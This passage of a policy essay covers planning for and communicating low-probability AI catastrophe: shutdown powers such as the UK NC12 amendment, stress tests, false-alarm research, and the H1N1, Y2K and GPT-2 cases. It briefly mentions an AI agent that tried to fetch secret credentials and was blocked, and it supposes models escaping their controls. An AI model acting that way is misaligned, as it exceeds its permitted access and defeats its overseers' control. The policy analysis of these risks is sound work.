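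Mengesha and colleagues add that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Mengesha proposes a public registry to make commitments harder to abandon. A public authority would publish crisis scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses, including what would trigger them and the resources set aside. The authority could then find gaps between the plans before a crisis. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

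The bond would have to be large, because a company that expects a pause to cost $2 billion has a financial reason to forfeit a $500 million bond and carry on. A registry also can't stop a company from filing a weak promise, though officials could compare that promise with those of its rivals.

### The British shutdown power

A law can bind companies that would rather not make a promise. In March 2026, Alex Sobel MP and his co-sponsors proposed amendment NC12 to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have allowed ministers to create a power to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text, which answers the four questions as follows.

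| Question | NC12 |
|---|---|
| What is the trigger? | An AI system in a data centre has caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and this poses a "catastrophic risk". |
| What is the action? | Shutting down the data centre or the AI system. |
| Who decides? | The Secretary of State, who must report to Parliament within seven days. |
| How do they measure it? | The minister needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that the conditions are met. |

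The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. It gives no figure, so a court might have to decide whether 3% is a reasonable likelihood. The trigger also requires a compromise that has already begun, so it would not cover a dangerous system that had passed every test and had not attacked anything.

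NC12 would also have required operators to install shutdown equipment, set up secure communications with the minister and hold regular drills. These duties make a later shutdown possible, and justifying them requires much less confidence that the risk is real than justifying a shutdown does. They may have been the most useful part of the amendment, since the bill already gave ministers separate powers to issue directions in the interests of national security. If the government had closed an operator's premises to enforce the duties, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

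Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the government did not endorse NC12. The Commons debated it with other amendments on 16 June. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones then proposed his own "kill switch" in the House of Lords, and the government resisted that too, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

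That reply addresses a broader proposal than NC12, which would have let a minister switch off one system in one building. A better objection is that a copy of the same system might be running abroad. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents. He thinks they came from badly configured test environments, and that knowing which passwords and networks an agent could reach would have helped more. This is a good argument for prevention, since a government that relied only on shutdowns would act late, but it doesn't show that a shutdown would be useless once prevention had failed.

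The government did accept a smaller request. In February a minister opposed singling out AI in the bill's incident-reporting rules because this would give "undue priority" to one source of risk (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). But on 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to help it understand how AI causes cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

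The new clause also has a trigger, which may be too narrow. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that the government can gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. An agent at his firm tried to fetch secret credentials, but the firm's defences stopped it, so no incident occurred and any report would be voluntary. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. At the start of December, the government was still promising to pass the bill and planned another amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

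### Bills in the United States

American legislators have proposed measures at both ends of the table. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September 2026. People involved in the talks thought it was the only realistic chance of a law before the November elections. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, and colleagues who supported it would have to accept an immediate restriction. Representative Ted Lieu wanted any federal law to include a shutdown requirement.

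California has gone further on measurement. Two new laws require the state to designate independent organisations to assess new models by 2028 and to register AI auditors by 2029. Neither law includes a shutdown requirement, which was part of a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. But OpenAI's handling of Astra lacked someone with no commercial interest in the result to judge whether the trigger had been met, and independent assessors could fill that role. Legislators can vote for independent assessment without forecasting a catastrophe.

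### Rules that put the tail on the agenda every year

All these requests depend on someone raising the subject. Banks and insurers have to examine severe outcomes on a fixed schedule, whether or not their directors are worried.

Each year, the US Federal Reserve calculates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The 2025 scenario included 10% unemployment and a one-third fall in house prices. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed doesn't assign the scenario a probability, so a bank can't avoid the test by arguing that such a recession is unlikely.

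A stress test gives little protection against risks that its scenario leaves out. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after interest rates had risen steeply, but rates fell in the Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenario that year. The bank had also grown so recently that it was not yet subject to the test. Banks that can predict the scenario may prepare more for the test than for a crisis.

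The Solvency II standard for European insurers and its British successor do use a probability, requiring insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one in 200 outcomes over the next year.

Applying such a cut-off to AI would bring back the disagreement it was meant to avoid. The superforecasters' 0.73% chance of catastrophe by 2050 averages about one in 3,800 a year, and the AI experts' 5% about one in 550. Both are too improbable for a one-in-200 rule to include. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about one in 100 a year, which the rule would include. The standard works for insurers because they can estimate the cut-off from long records of fires and storms. Like any percentile, it also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

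### When the worst case becomes another central forecast

British emergency planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst version they consider plausible after leaving out very unlikely ones. In the government's 2017 National Risk Register, these scenarios included up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and up to 100 from a new infectious disease. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

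The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on one influenza scenario and on coping with the deaths, and had thought too little about how to prevent the disease from spreading. Mengesha and colleagues note that the planners also failed to anticipate transmission by people without symptoms. The planners had considered an unlikely, severe outcome, but they relied on that single scenario much as other officials rely on a central forecast. The inquiry recommended that the government rely less on reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

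According to Mengesha and colleagues, the national assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a yearly likelihood below one in 100,000. Even the superforecasters' figure for 2050 is far above that threshold, so the likelihood rule wouldn't exclude AI risk, but the two-year limit would for anyone who expects the danger to come later. An official could ask for a longer horizon without taking a view on the probability.

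### The Bernanke review

The Bank of England faced a milder version of the same problem. It had badly underestimated the inflation of 2021 and 2022, as had most other forecasters, and asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His report, *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), advised the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and publish alternative scenarios showing how it might respond if events differed from that forecast.

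Bernanke also advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which surround the central forecast with shaded bands for less likely outcomes. The Bank had published them since the 1990s, so its readers already had a distribution. But the charts did not show what might push inflation into the outer bands or what the Bank would do then, both of which a scenario can describe.

The Bank has adopted part of this advice. In May 2025 it published two scenarios beside its central projection, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025, the minutes of its interest-rate committee have included a statement from each member, so readers can see which risks concern each of them. The Bank kept its central projection, and the scenarios dealt with inflation a little higher or lower than expected. They show that an institution can rely less on one forecast, but not that it will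 plan for a catastrophe.

### What an AI equivalent would require

| Part of the rule | Bank stress test | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A severe recession | Several different crises, such as agents spreading through rented computers or criminals using AI to make a pathogen |
| Who sets it | The central bank | A body independent of AI companies and of the department that promotes the industry |
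| Measurement | Capital left after the losses | Hours needed to detect and contain the system, and whether anyone has the legal power to act |
| Pass mark | A minimum level of capital | For example, every cloud provider can cut off a named customer within 30 minutes |
| Consequence of failing | The bank must hold more capital | The department publishes a plan to fix the gap, and the company delays its next release |

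Britain could add AI crises to its existing National Capabilities Assessment without creating a new institution. Mengesha and colleagues report that the 2026 assessment covered 23 kinds of emergency response and that, for the first time, a team tried to find weaknesses in it. To write the AI scenarios, the government could draw on work such as Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps how six kinds of danger could lead step by step to harm.

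Capital is the hardest part to copy. A bank's capital absorbs losses from a property crash or a war equally well, so a regulator can reduce many dangers to one number. AI risk has no equivalent. In the pilot study, some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A country with 11 of those 12 capabilities could still fail, so an average score would be misleading. The regulator would have to publish each gap separately.

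It would also need information that companies now keep private, including how their models behaved in internal tests. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) notes that in October the British government said it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. Without those reports, the people writing next year's scenarios would learn only from actual accidents.

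## Staying credible when the catastrophe does not happen

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, and the estimate is right. In 99 cases out of 100, the ten years will pass without one, and people will remember a warning that came to nothing. Someone who gives 50 separate warnings like this has a 61% chance of never seeing one come true. The adviser needs to explain this to the minister at the first briefing, because the same explanation will sound like an excuse ten years later.

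The adviser can also explain that a period without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a low estimate of the risk. Suppose the adviser puts the risk at 1% a year, a sceptic puts it at 0.01%, and the minister thinks they are equally likely to be right. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4% if the adviser is right and 99.9% if the sceptic is. After ten such years, the probability the minister gives to the adviser being right should fall from 50% to 47.5%. If the adviser had said 20% a year, it should fall from 50% to about 10%.

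Years without a catastrophe count heavily against people who were confident of one, but hardly at all against people who gave it a small chance. Track records therefore do little to expose advisers who exaggerate a small risk, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor raise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have used them to study whether false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

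Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done within a month of a severe storm. In a county where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took protective action were about 18% lower. Yet most people did not know how common false alarms were, with 65% rating their frequency at one or two out of ten although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. False alarms that people barely notice seem unlikely to discourage them from taking protective action, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

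*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between false alarms and a weaker response to later warnings in surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. False alarms may still weaken later responses, but the evidence is mixed.

One possible remedy is to warn less often. LeClerc tested this on 388 students using a version of the road-salting game. The game had 60 winter nights, and it froze on 18 of them. Salting cost $1,000, and students lost $5,000 if bare roads froze. A computer advised students to salt when the chance of frost reached a threshold, which the experimenters varied. In the table, a compliance score of 1 means that students made the same choices as those who received no advice, and a higher score means that they followed the advice more.

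| Computer advises salting at | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance | Trust, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 |

Salting was worth its cost once the chance of a freeze reached 20%, so even the best possible advice produced false alarms almost two-thirds of the time. Waiting for a 40% chance reduced that share only to about half, and the computer then missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Students trusted the computer most when it used the 40% threshold, but they followed its advice least. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their decisions, trust or compliance.

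*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found that students made better decisions when advice included the chance of frost. At the 20% threshold, adding it reduced the average expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 a night to $991, against a best possible $920, and raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. The paper concluded that warnings should include a probability.

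*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested warnings in a game of 100 rounds. In one version, players could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100, which made sense only when the chance of the loss was above 75%. When paying was the better choice, players who saw only a computer's recommendation paid 62% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw only the probability and 82% for those who saw both. False alarms made all three groups less likely to pay in later rounds, but the effect was largest among players who saw only recommendations. Explaining how the computer reached its recommendation was no substitute for giving the probability.

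An official who hears about AI gets far fewer than 60 or 100 rounds of quick feedback, and neither game tested a chance as low as 1%. When risks are that low, raising the threshold for warnings also does little to reduce false alarms. If an adviser warned only about risks of at least 2%, up to 98% of the warnings would still be false alarms.

What people are told afterwards may matter more. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning given without good reason. An adviser whose warning doesn't come true can try to show that it was reasonable by explaining what the evidence was at the time. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about their warnings, which can reduce scepticism.

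### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In 2009 European health authorities prepared for a severe pandemic, but it turned out to be mild. Mexico and the United States confirmed cases of a new H1N1 influenza virus on 23 April, and Britain confirmed its first two on 27 April, according to the British government's independent review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010). Early figures from Mexico were unreliable, so nobody knew how deadly the virus was. On 16 July, England's Chief Medical Officer cited a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths, which newspapers put in their headlines.

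The H1N1 virus killed 457 people in Britain, and the response cost £1.2 billion (Williams, 2010). On 24 June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2010) said that the World Health Organization had "vastly overrated" the danger. In its resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, the Assembly complained of wasted money, unjustified fears and a lack of openness about how the authorities had made decisions. On 1 July, Hine's review called the British response "proportionate and effective".

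The death toll alone can't show who was right. Suppose there was a one in ten chance of 65,000 deaths, and the response would have prevented a tenth of them. On average, it would have prevented 650 deaths, at about £1.8 million each. That is well below the range of values that American agencies use for preventing a death, so the spending could have been sensible even though the pandemic was mild. With a one in 100 chance, the cost would rise to £18 million a death, and the critics would have a much better case. If officials had published their probability in July, both sides could have checked it.

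More than half of the money, about £655 million, paid for vaccine contracts and stockpiles to prepare for an influenza pandemic. It is fairer to judge this spending by what officials knew when they signed the contracts than by what the virus did later.

The figure of 65,000 deaths was a planning scenario, but the headlines made it sound like a forecast. The national plan had a worse case of 750,000 additional deaths. Hine asked the government's chief scientist to have a group review how planners calculated such scenarios, but did not recommend a different figure. The 2017 risk register still used 750,000.

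### When success looks like a false alarm

A predicted catastrophe can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing these programs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been imaginary.

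A quiet New Year in 2000 was almost equally likely whether or not the Y2K danger was real. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was real, and that if it was, the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing serious trouble. The quiet night should have lowered their estimate that the danger was real only from 50% to 49%. To learn more, they would have needed evidence that should differ depending on whether the danger was real.

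Italy and South Korea started preparing for Y2K later than the United States and spent less, yet they had few serious failures. If a real danger would have given such countries a 60% chance of visible trouble, their quiet New Year should lower the estimated probability that the danger was real from 50% to about 29%. The comparison is imperfect, because countries that prepared less may have depended less on old software, and some received repaired programs from foreign suppliers.

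The faults themselves are more direct evidence that the problem was real. Engineers could set a system's clock forward before the date and record what failed. Some systems still failed when they were in use. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days. The repairs probably prevented many failures of this kind, but these cases do little to support predictions that whole societies would break down.

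An AI testing institute that runs for ten years without a catastrophe will face the same doubts. It can prepare by recording every dangerous fault it finds, whether the developer fixed it, and what happened with similar models that nobody tested.

### GPT-2 and the years that pass

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is a well-known supposed false alarm about AI. In February 2019, the company announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

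The delay might have prevented harm, but as with the unprotected countries, there is evidence of what happened without the precaution. In August 2019, two recent graduates released their own copy of the full-sized model, and no obvious wave of misuse followed. This suggests that the immediate danger was small. OpenAI had not predicted a catastrophe, though, and withholding a model for nine months had few downsides. It had publicly promised to discuss the policy again after six months, but it had not said how much misuse would justify waiting longer.

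Forecasts that name a year create a bigger problem. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that academics may mean the year as a median, while most people think they can start complaining once it arrives and nothing has happened. He expects this in 2027 because of the AI 2027 scenario. He also quotes Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later, Amodei said it would "possibly" arrive by then and almost certainly by 2030. If 2027 passes quietly, critics will probably quote the first statement.

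Kokotajlo's forecast makes 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top experts, with a 27% chance that it happens by the end of that year and a 50% chance by 2030. If 2028 ends without such AI and nothing else changes, his chance of arrival by 2030 should fall to about 32%. He could publish that calculation now to show later that he hadn't invented it to explain away a failure.

Forecasts also move in both directions. Between 2023 and the publication of Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's dates moved later, while those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects slower progress, moved earlier. A forecaster who learns from evidence should sometimes make each kind of change, though a reader may take a later date as a retreat and an earlier one as panic.

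An honest forecaster shouldn't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. Suppose an adviser puts the risk at 5% and expects an important test result next year. If there is a one in five chance that the result will raise the estimate to 13%, there must be a four in five chance that it will lower it to 3%, since 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. A small cut is therefore more likely than a large increase in this example. Estimates can also rise before they fall sharply, as the estimated risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 did. An adviser whose estimate has only risen should expect questions.

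### What to say at the first briefing

An adviser could put these points in an invented statement such as this:

> We put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2036 at 1%. We therefore expect 2037 to begin without one, which would not show that we were wrong. We would halve our estimate if independent testers, with full access, spent two years trying to make leading models escape their controls and failed. We would double it if a model escaped and its developer needed more than a day to shut it down. We will publish our estimate every January, with our reasons, even if it hasn't changed.

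The conditions for lowering the estimate matter most, because they show that the adviser isn't just campaigning for a cause. They should be results that a sceptic would agree are less likely if the danger is real. Each yearly revision should show the earlier figures, so readers can see whether the adviser ever lowers the estimate.

Short-term forecasts can give an adviser some of the track record that a 1% forecast can't. The adviser might give a 30% chance that testers will report an escape within a year, and make 10 or 20 similar predictions. If the adviser's 30% predictions come true about three times in ten, an official has some reason to trust the adviser's judgment about AI. The record still wouldn't prove that the 1% forecast was right.

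Scenarios should go in a separate document from the forecast, with each scenario's probability on the first page and no year in the title, to avoid the confusion that *AI 2027* caused. Ord adds that people who take later dates seriously should be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI takes longer to arrive.

### How to tell whether the communication worked

An adviser can test whether an official has understood a small probability by asking, a few weeks after the briefing, for the range of estimates, the event and the period. This is a better measure than applause, alarm or signatures. The adviser should also ask how likely it is that the event won't happen. Someone who heard "1% by 2036" should answer about 99%. If they say that disaster is coming, the briefing frightened them but they didn't understand the probability, and they will probably feel misled when the disaster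 doesn't come.

The second test is whether a plan changed. The adviser can compare the documents from before and after the briefing, looking for a new budget line, an earlier start date or a named official with a new duty, but a speech doesn't count. The change might have happened anyway, so the adviser can also check whether similar departments made it without a briefing. An unchanged plan doesn't always mean the briefing failed. An official who can restate the range and applies the cost-loss rule has understood the message, even if they reject the measure as too expensive.

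After a year without a catastrophe, the adviser should check whether the money is still in the budget, whether staff still run the drills, and whether a new minister can explain what both are for. If the department has cut the programme because testers found less danger than expected, that is a sound use of the forecast. A cut made only because the year was quiet suggests that nobody absorbed the first thing the adviser should have told them, that most years would pass without a catastrophe.
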